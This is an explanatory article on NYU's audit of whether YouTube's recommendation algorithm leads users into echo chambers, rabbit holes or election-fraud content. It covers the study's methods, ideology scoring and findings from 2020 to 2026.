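# The NYU audit of YouTube's recommendation algorithm by Joshua A. Tucker and colleagues

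## The claim that YouTube radicalizes its users, and why it was hard to test (2016 to 2020)

In the fall of 2020, researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) recorded what YouTube recommended to real people logged in to their own accounts, while controlling what those people clicked. The six authors were Megan A. Brown, James Bisbee, Angela Lai, Richard Bonneau, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua A. Tucker, a political scientist who helped found the center. Their 2022 working paper, *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, and the revised article that the CSMaP team published in *Political Communication* in 2026 tested the popular belief that YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos to suggest next, leads ordinary people toward political extremism.

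This belief drew much of its attention because YouTube reaches so many people. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, the NYU team's summary of its work, reports that in 2021, 81% of American adults said they used the site and 22%, or roughly 55 million people, said they regularly got news there. By YouTube's own account, recommendations drive most of the viewing. The usual figure, about 70% of watch time, comes from a single remark by Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, at the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2018. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018) reported it as 70%, while CBS News' *CES* (2018) gave it as "more than 75 percent". Later writers often repeat the figure as a share of views, though it refers to time spent watching.

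### How the recommendation algorithm works

In 2016, Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin outlined the system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. The system they described has two stages. A first model picks a few hundred candidates out of millions of videos. A second model scores those candidates, and the viewer sees the highest-scoring ones.

The first stage treats the choice of videos as a prediction problem: given what this person has done on YouTube so far, what will they watch next? Each video has a vector, a list of numbers that the system learns from viewing data. To describe a user, the system averages the vectors of the videos that the person has watched, does much the same with past searches, and adds demographic and geographic details. A neural network turns all of this into a single user vector, as The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube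 recommendations* (2016) explains. The last step is a softmax, a formula that converts any set of scores into probabilities. Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, a companion study from the same NYU team, reproduce it with small changes of notation. In its usual form it reads:

P(next video = i | U, C) = exp(vᵢ · u) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · u)

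U is the user, C is the context, u is the vector that represents the two together, and vᵢ is the vector of video i. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, so videos whose vectors point the same way as u get high scores. The sum in the denominator runs over every video in the library and makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that the library holds three videos, that vectors have only two entries, and that the user's vector is (1, 0.5).

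| Video | Vector | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign speech | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 55% |
| Political comedy | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 33% |
| Cooking lesson | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 12% |

When the user watches the speech, the video joins their history, and their vector moves a little in its direction, say to (1.2, 0.4). The same calculation then gives the speech and anything very like it 63%, the comedy 28% and the cooking lesson 9%, so one click has narrowed the forecast.

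The second stage estimates how long the viewer would watch each candidate. The engineers chose watch time over clicks because ranking by clicks favors "clickbait", deceptively packaged videos that people open and soon abandon. Bisbee and colleagues describe the target as clicks per impression, but the engineers, quoted in The Morning Paper, say it is watch time. In January 2019 YouTube reported that it had added likes, dislikes and viewer surveys as signals and had made hundreds of changes in the previous year, so the 2016 paper explains the principle but does not describe the system that researchers later audited.

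Neither stage, as published, has a term for politics or extremity, but political patterns can still enter through the data. If the same people tend to watch two channels, training gives the two channels' videos similar vectors, and YouTube will suggest one channel's videos to viewers of the other. The debate about radicalization is over whether this process merely reflects people's tastes or leads them to new ones.

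### From the 2016 election to Caleb Cain

A few weeks after Donald Trump won the 2016 presidential election, Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, published an analysis of what YouTube had recommended on the eve of the vote. He wrote that "more than 80% of recommended videos were favorable to Trump", whether the first search had been for Trump or for Hillary Clinton. The Markup's *Investigating YouTube’s Ideological “Rabbit Hole”* (2022) treats this analysis as the start of the debate. Chaslot's project, AlgoTransparency, ran a program that used an account with no viewing history. The program searched for a candidate's name, clicked on the first recommended video six times in a row, repeated this many times and averaged the results.

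The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the available election videos favored Trump. It also measures slant, and a system could favor one candidate for everyone without making anyone's recommendations more extreme as they keep watching.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci brought the idea of escalation to a wide public with her essay "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer", published in *The New York Times* in March 2018. Ingram (2018), in *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization*, recounts that she searched for political topics during the 2016 campaign and noticed that the recommended videos were more extreme and inflammatory, whatever she searched for. She reported that left-wing topics led to left-wing conspiracy theories and conservative topics to conservative ones. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called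 the exercise informal and unscientific, but added that *The Wall Street Journal* had come to similar conclusions a month earlier with the help of a former YouTube engineer.

Tufekci also offered a mechanism. YouTube earns money from attention, and its algorithm, she wrote, seemed to have concluded that people are drawn to content "more extreme than what they started with". That premise doesn't follow from the standard model of viewer preferences that Bisbee and colleagues write down. In the model, α is the viewer's position on some scale of belief, a is the position of a video, and the value of watching is −(α − a)² when there is only one dimension. For a conservative viewer at +1, a video at +1 has the maximum value of 0, while a more extreme video at +2 and a moderate one at 0 each have a value of −1. An algorithm that served this viewer perfectly would settle around +1. This would produce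 an echo chamber, in which people see mostly what they already believe, but it would not lead them to more extreme videos. For that to happen, viewers must have some taste for content beyond their own position, or their position must shift as they watch. Bisbee and colleagues grant the first possibility in a footnote about the "perverse utility" that some users may find in grotesque or extreme material.

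In June 2019, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, illustrated the theory with "The Making of a YouTube Radical", a front-page report on a young man named Caleb Cain. Cain retold the story two months later in PBS's *Caleb Cain and Kevin Roose on Radicalization and YouTube* (2019). He had dropped out of college, gone home to West Virginia and become depressed. He looked for self-help videos and found Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian broadcaster who mixed life advice with libertarian and later far-right politics. At times Cain watched more than eight hours of YouTube a day. He eventually listened to the white nationalist Jared Taylor and came to believe that races differ by nature in intelligence.

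In addition to Cain's memory, Roose had Cain's YouTube history, and he went through some 12,000 videos. The history shows the order in which Cain watched videos but not the recommendations he passed over, so it cannot establish how far the algorithm led him and how far he went looking. Roose also said that about three quarters of the people with far-right views he had talked to got started on YouTube, but that proportion does not measure risk without a count of the people who watched similar videos and did not change their minds. The second half of Cain's history fits the theory less well, because videos by left-wing YouTubers on the same subjects drew him out again. He told PBS that YouTube could draw a viewer out of an ideology as easily as it could push one in.

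Some people who took the far right on YouTube seriously thought the focus on the algorithm was too narrow. Becca Lewis, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, had mapped what she called the "Alternative Influence Network", a set of pundits, scholars and celebrities who used the site to promote positions from libertarianism to white nationalism. She made this argument in a January 2020 essay, which survives as a MediaWell extract titled *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*. Cain's account of Molyneux as a father figure supports her, because he was describing loyalty to a person, which can bring a viewer back without any recommendation.

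### YouTube's change of 2019

YouTube had already announced a correction by the time Roose's report appeared. On January 25, 2019, a day after BuzzFeed reported that recommendations drifted toward conspiracy videos, the company promised to take "a closer look" at the problem (Kelleher 2019, *Up Next*). It said it would begin to recommend less "borderline content", meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and less content that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about the attacks of September 11, 2001. Human evaluators would rate videos, and their ratings would train the software that decided which ones to recommend less.

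YouTube said the change would affect less than 1% of the content on the site, and at first only a very small set of videos in the United States. Those videos would stay up, and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to people who subscribed to the channels.

In June, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that American watch time of such content from recommendations had fallen by over 50%. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported more than 30 changes since January and an average drop of 70%, this time for recommendations from channels to which the viewer did not subscribe. This figure is unrelated to Mohan's 70%. YouTube compared four weeks in September and October with the start of the program in January. YouTube defined the category, picked the measure and held the data, and the Mozilla Foundation called the announcement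 a small step from a company with "a long history of dismissing independent researchers". The changes also made the radicalization claim harder to test, because Chaslot and Tufekci had described the algorithm as it was in 2016 and a study in 2020 would be examining a different one.

### The first large audits

Meanwhile, academic researchers were collecting quantitative data. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied three communities of channels: the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of commentators such as Jordan Peterson; the "alt-lite", which is further to the right; and the "alt-right", which includes white nationalists such as Richard Spencer. An early draft of their study covered 331,849 videos from 360 channels, with 79 million comments and over 2 million recommendations, according to notes on Coconote, a note-taking service. The team tracked commenters over time and found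 users moving from the milder communities to the more extreme ones. They also found that a viewer could follow recommendations from Intellectual Dark Web channels to alt-lite ones, and from both of these to the alt-right.

In 2020, Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev compared recommendations across political channels and came to the much more reassuring conclusion that the algorithm favored mainstream media. The two results conflict less than the headlines about them suggested. A path from Peterson to Spencer can exist even if most recommendations lead to cable news, and Ribeiro's migrating commenters may have reached more extreme channels through recommendations, a search or a link from a friend.

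Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected that Ledwich and Zaitsev had used no personalized accounts. Their data showed what YouTube recommends to a user with no viewing history, but the radicalization claim is about users who have one. In the three-video example above, this amounts to calculating the probabilities without u. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to Chaslot's figure, which supported the opposite conclusion. Bisbee and colleagues cite the dispute when they write that nobody yet knows how unpersonalized data affect the validity of such measurements.

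### What the platform offers and what the viewer chooses

Researchers can study real people by asking volunteers to donate their watch histories, but these histories can't separate the algorithm's influence from the viewer's preferences. What a person watches depends on both what YouTube offers (the supply) and what the person picks from it (the demand). Two viewers could each have a history of 80% conservative videos for different reasons. YouTube might have shown the first a list that was 80% conservative, from which he chose without regard to politics, and shown the second an even mix, from which she chose a conservative video four times out of five. The algorithm caused the skew only in the first case, but more watch history wouldn't help researchers tell the two cases apart.

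The usual statistical controls do not help much either. A researcher who finds that conspiracy-minded users get more conspiracy videos would normally rule out other explanations by comparing people of the same party, age and education. Bisbee and colleagues point out that YouTube uses such traits, or traces of them, to infer what a person wants. Holding them constant removes part of the process being studied, and a finding of no difference might then mean only that the algorithm cannot distinguish between users who share those traits.

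Scraping solves the problem of demand, because a program that visits YouTube and copies down the recommendations has no preferences to influence them, so whatever it records is supply. The program also has no viewing history. Brown told The Markup that such a bot can reveal something about the algorithm's default settings, but that ordinary users, who have histories, come across recommendations differently. Researchers can give a bot an invented history, as some later did, though Bisbee and colleagues doubted in 2022 that anyone knew how closely such a history resembles a real one.

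To get around both difficulties, the NYU researchers borrowed a method from older studies of discrimination in hiring and housing. In those studies, trained confederates follow a script, so any difference in treatment must come from the employer or landlord. The NYU participants stayed logged in so that the algorithm could use their real histories. In what the team called a traversal task, participants clicked through one recommendation after another by a fixed rule, whatever the videos were about.

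## How the 2020 audit collected recommendations and scored their politics

The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements. These were shown only to users in the United States with the Chrome browser and a desktop computer, because the recording software worked only in browsers built on Chrome. People who clicked on an advertisement in November 2020 reached an online survey, which checked that they were in the country and were not disguising their location. They then gave consent, installed a browser extension and logged in to their own YouTube accounts. Bisbee and colleagues describe these steps in an appendix to their election study. The shorter account in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) matches theirs on the extension, the login, the number of starting videos and the clicking rules.

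Each participant then received a link to a seed video and had to start there. The researchers drew it at random from a list of 15 political videos from across the spectrum and nine videos from non-political categories. They updated the list every week to keep it current and to replace videos that had disappeared. The random draw matters because a person who picked their own first video would reveal a preference before the recording began, and every later recommendation would partly reflect that preference.

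Suppose this participant's rule was to click the second recommendation. They opened the seed video, waited for the extension to copy the page, clicked the second video on the list, and repeated this for 20 steps. The extension saved the page's code, so the researchers have the list this person actually saw. A page usually had about 20 recommendations, though a large screen or scrolling could add more, and the extension collected about 410 from the average participant in the election study. At the end, the extension displayed a completion code and uninstalled itself. The researchers asked about politics last because they wanted people's full attention for the clicking task, which was more complicated. Participants earned a $5 gift card, another $5 if they uploaded their YouTube watch history, and a place in a raffle for $500.

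### Fixed rules and free choice

Participants who followed a rule like this one were in what Brown and colleagues call the audit condition. Those in the preference condition clicked whichever recommendation interested them most. Comparing the two conditions shows how people's choices affect the recommendations, beyond what the algorithm does on its own.

The three publications from the project used different parts of the data:

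| Publication | Participants | Seed videos | How they clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election study (2022) | 361 | 24 | Five fixed rules |
| 2022 working paper | 527 | 25 | Five fixed rules |
| 2026 article | 1,639 | 24 | Fixed rules or free choice |

The published figures on the audit's participants are hard to reconcile. For their election study, Bisbee and colleagues surveyed 709 people between October 2 and December 9, 2020, and randomly assigned each to one of six rules. Five rules required always clicking the recommendation in a given position, from first to fifth, and the sixth allowed free choice, so about one person in six should have chosen freely. According to *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), a blog post about the 2026 article, half did. The article's sample is also more than twice as large, so at least 930 of its participants were not among the 709, and the election study's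 recruitment details may not apply to them.

The recordings let the researchers check whether people in the audit condition had followed instructions. The first video had to match the assigned seed, and each later video had to come from the right position on the page before it. Some people assigned to click the second recommendation sometimes clicked the third, usually because they had been told to skip advertisements, which lead away from YouTube, and films for rent, whose pages recommend only other films. The researchers dropped 23 of the election study's 361 participants for errors such as clicking seemingly at random or quitting after a few steps. No similar check is possible in the preference condition, since nobody else can tell which video a participant found most interesting.

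The participants were younger, better educated and more Democratic than Americans in general, and they did not represent YouTube's users either. Megan Brown told The Markup that the team had not weighted the sample to correct for this, and that about a third of the 2022 sample were Republicans. The election study, however, had 240 Democrats, 65 independents and 56 Republicans. Republicans made up only 16% of that sample, or about a third if independents are counted with them. The two samples are not identical, and the first wave of participants, in early October, may have been more Republican. If it wasn't, any comparison between the parties in the 2022 data rests on fairly few Republicans.

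### What a fixed rule isolates

A Democrat and a Republican who start on the same seed video and always click the second recommendation are watching the same video on the first page. If Republicans as a group get different recommendations from Democrats there, the difference must come from what YouTube knows about their accounts. By the second page they may be watching different videos, because different videos were second on their lists. From then on, differences between their lists reflect both their accounts and the videos the algorithm has led them to. The algorithm is still responsible for these differences, because neither user chose which videos to watch.

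In practice few participants had such an exact counterpart. With 24 seeds and five rules there are 120 combinations, or about three people for each in the election study. Bisbee and colleagues therefore used a regression, which in simplified notation reads:

yᵢ = β·xᵢ + δ(week) + α(seed) + γ(rule) + εᵢ

In this equation, y is the share of participant i's recommendations that are of the type under study, and x is a trait of the participant, in this case skepticism about the election. The next three terms remove the average effects of the week, the seed video and the rule, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β is the difference in recommendations associated with the trait. This assumes that the seed and the rule shift everyone's recommendations by about the same amount. The researchers think it unlikely that either one changes the personalized part of YouTube's recommendations.

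The rule removes the user's choice only during the session. The account still reflects years of earlier viewing, and Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for subscriptions. They could not tell whether YouTube was favoring certain content or whether some users had long ago subscribed to channels that began to produce it in the fall of 2020. Earlier recommendations may also have influenced those users' choices. The audit can therefore show how YouTube treated a set of existing accounts, but not how much of each account's history came from the user's own choices.

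A fixed rule also makes the session unlike ordinary use. Each click still moves the user's vector, as in the softmax example above, but now toward whichever video is in second place. After 15 such clicks, a conservative's recent history may look much less conservative than the person is, so the later pages could understate how differently YouTube normally treats conservatives and liberals. Participants also rarely stayed long on a video. If the system still ranked videos by expected watch time, as it did in 2016, such short visits would have provided little information about what participants liked.

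The preference condition comes closer to normal viewing, but participants still had to click recommendations for 20 steps, when they might otherwise have searched for something else or closed the page. In both conditions, the task left out search, the homepage and phones. Bisbee and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the homepage uses the same algorithm as the list beside a video. The task also took a single sitting, so it could not detect a change that builds up over months, as Caleb Cain's did.

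### From Reddit votes to an ideology score

At about 400 recommendations each, 1,639 participants would produce some 650,000, far too many to rate by hand even if many are repeats. The team needed to place any political video on a left-right scale automatically, so it used data from Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums called subreddits. Members of a subreddit vote posts up or down, and the votes determine each post's score. The method assumes that people vote for what they agree with, so a video that does well in r/Conservative is probably conservative. The resulting number describes the politics of the people who like a video rather than the argument it makes.

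To find political subreddits, the researchers started with 424 they had chosen by hand. They linked any two subreddits in which people had posted the same YouTube videos, using about 31 million posts from the end of 2011 to June 2021, and had an algorithm sort the network into small clusters. They kept every cluster that contained at least one of the original 424, then removed 37 subreddits that were not political enough, which left 819. Brookings outlines an earlier version of the method that used 1,230.

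The researchers then built a table with a row for each video and a column for each subreddit. They excluded subreddits with fewer than five videos and videos posted in fewer than three subreddits, which left 74,038 videos and 685 subreddits. The entry for a video in a subreddit is ln(x + 1), where x is the score of its post there, or zero if nobody posted it there or the score was negative. More than 99% of the entries are zeros. The logarithm keeps a few very popular posts from dominating, since it turns a score of 19 into 3.0 and a score of 1,999 into only 7.6.

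Correspondence analysis, a standard technique for tables of this kind, reduces each row to a position on a single axis. It starts by comparing every entry with what one would expect if politics played no part and popular videos simply did well everywhere:

sᵢⱼ = (pᵢⱼ − rᵢcⱼ) / √(rᵢcⱼ)

In this formula, pᵢⱼ is the entry for video i in subreddit j as a share of the table's total, rᵢ is the video's row total as a share of the same total, and cⱼ is the subreddit's column total as a share of it. The standardized residual s is positive when a video does better in a subreddit than its overall popularity would predict.

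Imagine a table with three videos and two subreddits:

| Video | Liberal subreddit: score → entry | Conservative subreddit: score → entry | Residuals | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 → 3.00 | 2 → 1.10 | +0.19, −0.19 | −1.21 |
| B | 6 → 1.95 | 6 → 1.95 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 → 1.10 | 19 → 3.00 | −0.19, +0.19 | +1.21 |

The entries add up to 12.08. Video A's entry in the liberal subreddit makes up 0.248 of that total, video A's whole row makes up 0.339, and the subreddit's whole column makes up 0.5. The entry's expected share is therefore 0.339 × 0.5 = 0.169, and its residual is (0.248 − 0.169)/√0.169, or 0.19. Singular value decomposition then finds the axis along which the residuals vary most, and here it places the videos at −0.71, 0 and +0.71. Dividing each number by the square root of the video's row share, one common way of scaling the result, gives the positions in the last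 column. The choice of which end is negative is arbitrary, and the team's scale has liberal videos on the negative side.

A table with 685 columns has many such axes, and the researchers kept only the first. The calculation does not require this axis to be political, but they interpret it as running from left to right because subreddits for supporters of Bernie Sanders and Andrew Yang are toward one end, r/The_Donald is toward the other, and general forums such as r/news are near the middle. On the full table, the scores range from −1.86 to 1.88.

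This still leaves out videos that nobody posted to those subreddits, including many that YouTube recommended to participants. The team therefore trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to predict a video's score from its title, channel name, description and tags. This text was available for 61,883 of the scored videos. The team used 49,970 of them to train the model and 2,631 to choose among versions of it. The predictions for the remaining 9,282 had a correlation of 0.891 with the Reddit scores and a root-mean-squared error of 0.42, a little under half a standard deviation.

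An error of that size makes any one video's score uncertain. It matters less for an average over 400 recommendations, where random errors mostly cancel out. But the model uses the channel's name as an input, so it may make the same mistake about all of a channel's videos, and averaging won't remove that error.

### How the score compares with human judgment

The test on the 9,282 videos shows that BERT can reproduce the Reddit scores. To check whether those scores measure ideology, the team asked human coders to compare pairs of videos and decide which was more liberal or more conservative. Lai, Brown and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Supplemental Appendix for Estimating the Ideology of Political YouTube Videos*. When the Reddit scores of two videos were within 0.25 of each other, the coders agreed with the scores 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for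 gaps between 0.5 and 1, and to 89% for gaps between 2 and 3. The scores can reliably distinguish a Sanders rally from a Trump rally, but they are much less useful for ranking two videos from the same side.

Other coders placed videos in one of seven categories from very liberal to very conservative. Their average rating had a correlation of 0.66 with the text-based score after the team excluded videos that at least a quarter of the coders called liberal and at least a quarter called conservative. With those videos included, the correlation was 0.61. It was not higher partly because the coders often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was only 0.519 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When exactly three people rated a video, all three put it on the same side only 41% of the time.

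Lai and colleagues also reviewed the roughly 30 videos on which the score and the coders disagreed most, and concluded that the score was usually more reasonable. In six cases, coders had labeled a far-left video conservative, often because it attacked Joe Biden or Kamala Harris. These cases are persuasive, though the researchers were judging their own measure. They also show how much a single left-right scale leaves out, since hostility to the Democratic establishment comes from both the left and the right.

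The far end of the scale matters most for a study of radicalization. When the team compared its scores with labels that earlier researchers had given to whole channels, the far left, left, center and right had clearly different scores, but channels labeled "right" and "far right" had similar ones. The team suggests that these two groups may be more alike than their labels imply. Another possibility is that the same people on Reddit vote for both, in which case the method cannot separate them. A viewer who went from mainstream conservative commentary to white nationalism might then barely move on the scale. Scores at the extremes are also less certain. When Lai and colleagues recalculated the scores 250 times on random resamples of the videos, the standard error averaged 0.11 but was larger toward both ends.

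### Where zero lies, and what happens to music videos

In correspondence analysis, zero is the average of the table, with each video weighted by its total votes. That average may not be the political center, so a positive score means only that a video is more conservative than the average. Suppose the small table above gains a fourth video, D, with exactly the same votes as C. Video B is equally popular with liberals and conservatives, and its votes haven't changed, but its score falls from 0 to −0.30, or mildly liberal, because the collection has become more conservative.

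The evidence is mixed on whether zero on the team's scale marks the political center. The team scored the browsing histories of 345 people who had watched political videos on YouTube between May and July 2020. The median video was at −0.36 for Democrats, +0.53 for Republicans and +0.26 for independents, which puts independents much closer to Republicans. Perhaps independents who watch politics on YouTube lean conservative, or perhaps zero is somewhat to the left of what an independent would call the middle. The sample included only 48 independents, so their figure is rough. But Lai and colleagues also found that the 106 videos watched by both Democrats and Republicans had an average score of 0.014, about what one would expect if zero were the center.

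Comparisons between groups, or between early and late steps, do not depend on where zero lies. If the average recommendation goes from −0.1 to +0.2, it has moved right wherever the center is. The study's description of the end point as "moderately conservative" is less certain, because +0.2 is also close to what the typical independent was watching.

Non-political videos pose a different problem, because the team designed the score for political ones. Nine of the 24 seeds were not political, and the page for a sports video recommends mostly sports. BERT will produce a number for any text, including the description of a guitar lesson. According to the team's Brookings article, the method can estimate ideology for all the videos that participants encountered, so the 2022 analysis may have scored everything. CSMaP's summary of the 2026 article does not mention removing non-political videos.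 Even in the Reddit sample, coders judged about 30% of the 937 videos they rated to be non-political or unrelated to American politics.

The way the model scores non-political videos could affect the results. Suppose it gives each of them a 0, and the political videos on a participant's pages average +0.6 throughout the session. If five of the 20 recommendations on an early page are political, the page's average is 0.15. If 15 of the 20 are political by the end, the average rises to 0.45. That would look like a drift to the right, although YouTube had only recommended more political videos. Scoring only the political videos would avoid this, but then the early pages of someone who started on a music video might have almost nothing to score.

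## What the study found, and what changed between 2022 and 2026

All 527 participants in the 2022 working paper chose which recommendations to click by a fixed rule, so the NYU team attributed any differences between their recommendations to the algorithm. The team grouped participants as self-described liberals, moderates or conservatives, and divided the 20 steps of the session into four blocks. By the last block, conservatives were getting slightly more conservative videos than liberals. The gap was statistically significant but very small, and the two groups' recommendations still largely overlapped. Brown and colleagues concluded that the algorithm "does, in fact, push real users into mild ideological echo chambers", and that the gap grew the longer people followed its recommendations.

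"Echo chamber" is a strong term for such a small difference. In their Brookings article, the researchers called the echo chambers "(very) mild" and noted that the variety of recommendations shrank only very slightly during the session.

They also found that recommendations moved to the right in all three political groups as the session went on. This shift was modest too, but much larger than the gap between liberals' and conservatives' recommendations. Brown told The Markup that the recommendations ended up at around "The Wall Street Journal level of conservative", which she did not consider particularly extreme.

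### Fourteen people in rabbit holes

An average can hide a few people with very different experiences, so the researchers also inspected each participant's path by eye. In 2022 they defined a "rabbit hole" as a process in which someone starts with varied recommendations and ends up with extreme and narrow ones. Recommendations counted as extreme if they were more liberal or more conservative than 95% of all recommendations in the study, and as narrow if their variance was below 0.4 on a scale from −2 to +2. The researchers found 14 participants who fit this definition, or 2.7% of the sample.

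A variance of 0.4 means a standard deviation of 0.63, which still allows considerable variety. If a person's recommendations averaged +1.2 and followed a bell curve, about two thirds of them would fall between +0.6 and +1.8. A score of +0.6 is close to that of the median political video Republicans watched in the team's browsing data, and +1.8 is near the end of the scale.

The cutoff for extremity depends on what the other participants saw. For example, YouTube could remove many of its most conservative videos and so lower the 95th percentile from +1.0 to +0.7. A person whose recommendations averaged +0.8 both before and after the removal would count as being in a rabbit hole only after it. The cutoff also doesn't match the ordinary meaning of extremism. The Brookings article explains "increasingly extreme" as more conservative than Fox News, which is far less extreme than the Holocaust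 denial and white supremacy it mentions when introducing rabbit holes.

Fourteen is also a small number to base a rate on. The Wilson interval, which works well for small proportions, gives a sense of the uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 14/527 (0.0266), n = 527, and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.6% to 4.4%.

Brown told The Markup that these people were outliers, but that 3% of everyone on YouTube would be "a really big number of people". The study can't support that extrapolation. The interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and these participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook. The 3% is also closer to a rate per session than a rate per person, since someone who landed in a rabbit hole from one assigned seed video might not have from another. People who choose their own videos could end up in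 rabbit holes more or less often.

### Election fraud

Bisbee and colleagues used data from 361 participants in the same data collection to study a narrower question, whether YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already suspected it. The participants took part between October 29 and December 8, 2020, a period in which Donald Trump was disputing his defeat. They rated their concern about several kinds of fraud from 0 to 100.

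To find the relevant videos, the researchers used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that often occur together. The model estimated how much of each video's title, description and tags belonged to each of 150 topics. One topic contained by far the most fraud-related terms, such as "voter fraud", "recount" and the name of Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani. For each participant, the researchers added up the recommended videos' shares of this topic, so two videos that were each half about it counted as one.

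By this measure, YouTube showed the people least concerned about fraudulent ballots about 3.8 videos on the topic, out of some 410 recommendations. The most concerned got about 11.9, roughly three times as many but still under 3% of the total.

Many of these videos did not support Trump's claims. Human coders labeled 6,006 videos to which the topic models had given at least a slight fraud score:

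| Position on Trump's fraud claims | Videos |
|---|---|
| Endorsed them | 147 |
| Refuted them | 380 |
| Reported them neutrally | 208 |
| Not about election fraud | 5,271 |

The people most worried about fraudulent ballots got a larger share of videos that endorsed fraud claims or were neutral about them, and a smaller share that refuted them, than the least worried people did. Refuting videos were still the most common kind in every group. The coders classified the videos in 2021, after YouTube had removed many videos about election fraud, so they probably missed some that endorsed the claims. The loss seems limited, because only about 2% of all recommendations were missing, and skeptics' recommendations were no more likely to be missing than other people's.

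The researchers checked whether skeptics might have been getting more of whatever was popular that fall. They repeated the analysis for *Among Us*, a video game whose popularity on YouTube rose and fell at about the same time, and found no similar pattern. They also considered whether the videos had caused the skepticism, since participants answered the questions after the clicking task. This is unlikely, because most people spent only seconds on each video. The association was about as large, though less certain, when the researchers left out the 201 people who had averaged more than 30 seconds per video.

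It is harder to tell what the algorithm was responding to. The association weakened but did not disappear when Bisbee and colleagues controlled for demographics and party. Among the 153 people who had uploaded their watch histories, it also persisted after the researchers controlled for how conservative those histories were. They concluded that the algorithm was using more than people's past viewing. The test does not support that conclusion, because a history's average ideology does not show whether someone had already watched videos about election fraud, and the researchers did not control for subscriptions.

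The study also did not measure whether the recommendations affected anyone's beliefs. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics nevertheless wrote, in a subheading of *YouTube More Likely to Direct Election-Fraud Videos to Users Already Skeptical*, that the site's algorithms "perpetuate existing misperceptions". The paper itself suggests only that the videos may have increased or maintained skeptics' interest in the subject.

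YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez told the technology site Ars Technica that the study "doesn't accurately represent how our systems work", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. She said YouTube did not allow or recommend videos that advanced false claims about the election. But YouTube announced its crackdown on such videos on December 8, 2020, just as the data collection was ending, so the policy does not contradict what participants saw in November. When The Markup asked about the 2022 working paper, Hernandez sent a link to a description of the recommendation system and did not comment on the study.

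### The 2026 article

The 2026 article, which had 1,639 participants, added a preference condition in which people clicked freely. Republicans in that condition got somewhat more conservative recommendations than non-Republicans, but the difference disappeared in the audit condition, where participants followed fixed rules. Brown and colleagues now described the mild echo chambers as "primarily driven by user behavior".

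By contrast, the ideology of the video being watched strongly predicted the ideology of the next recommendations in both conditions. The two most recent videos mattered most, and the influence of earlier ones faded quickly. Brown and colleagues call this pattern a "content rabbit hole". The first page of each session is the cleanest test of the pattern because the researchers chose the seed video at random. If YouTube recommends more videos from the channel someone is watching, scoring errors shared by all of that channel's videos may exaggerate the pattern somewhat.

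The researchers found no radicalization pathways on average. Recommendations covered a narrower range as a session went on, but for both Democrats and Republicans they moved toward moderately conservative videos rather than the extreme of the user's own side.

It may seem odd that recommendations could follow the current video so closely without carrying people to the extremes. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the average score of the recommendations on a page is

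r = 0.6w + 0.1

where w is the score of the video being watched. Suppose also that people who follow a fixed rule click, on average, a video with the page's average score. Two people who start at opposite ends of the scale would then see the following averages:

| Page | Seed video at −1.5 | Seed video at +1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | +1.00 |
| 2 | −0.38 | +0.70 |
| 3 | −0.13 | +0.52 |
| 5 | +0.11 | +0.35 |
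| 10 | +0.24 | +0.26 |

Each page resembles the video before it, yet both people end up at about +0.25. If the Republican instead always chooses a video 0.2 to the right of the page's average, and the Democrat one 0.2 to the left, the Republican's recommendations will settle at +0.55 and the Democrat's at −0.05, even though the formula treats both people identically. Their choices create the gap. Because the algorithm recommends similar videos, the gap grows to 0.6, although their choices differ by only 0.4 relative to the page's average.

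The NYU results do not fit the pattern needed for recommendations to radicalize people who follow a fixed rule. The recommendations would have to be more extreme than the current video on average. If the formula were r = 1.2w, for example, a person who started at +1.0 would be at +1.2 after one page and +1.44 after two.

### How the two versions differ

| | 2022 working paper | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
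| Participants | 527 | 1,639 |
| How they clicked | Fixed rules | Fixed rules or free choice |
| Main groups compared | Liberals, moderates and conservatives | Republicans and non-Republicans |
| Test for echo chambers | Recommendations are similar to one another and centered on the user's views | Recommendations differ by party or watch history |
| Meaning of "rabbit hole" | Recommendations become extreme and narrow | Recommendations follow the current or recent videos |
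| Finding on echo chambers | Very mild, caused by the algorithm | Mild, caused mainly by users' choices |
| Finding on escalation | 14 people, or about 3% | None on average |
| Overall direction | Moderately conservative | Moderately conservative |

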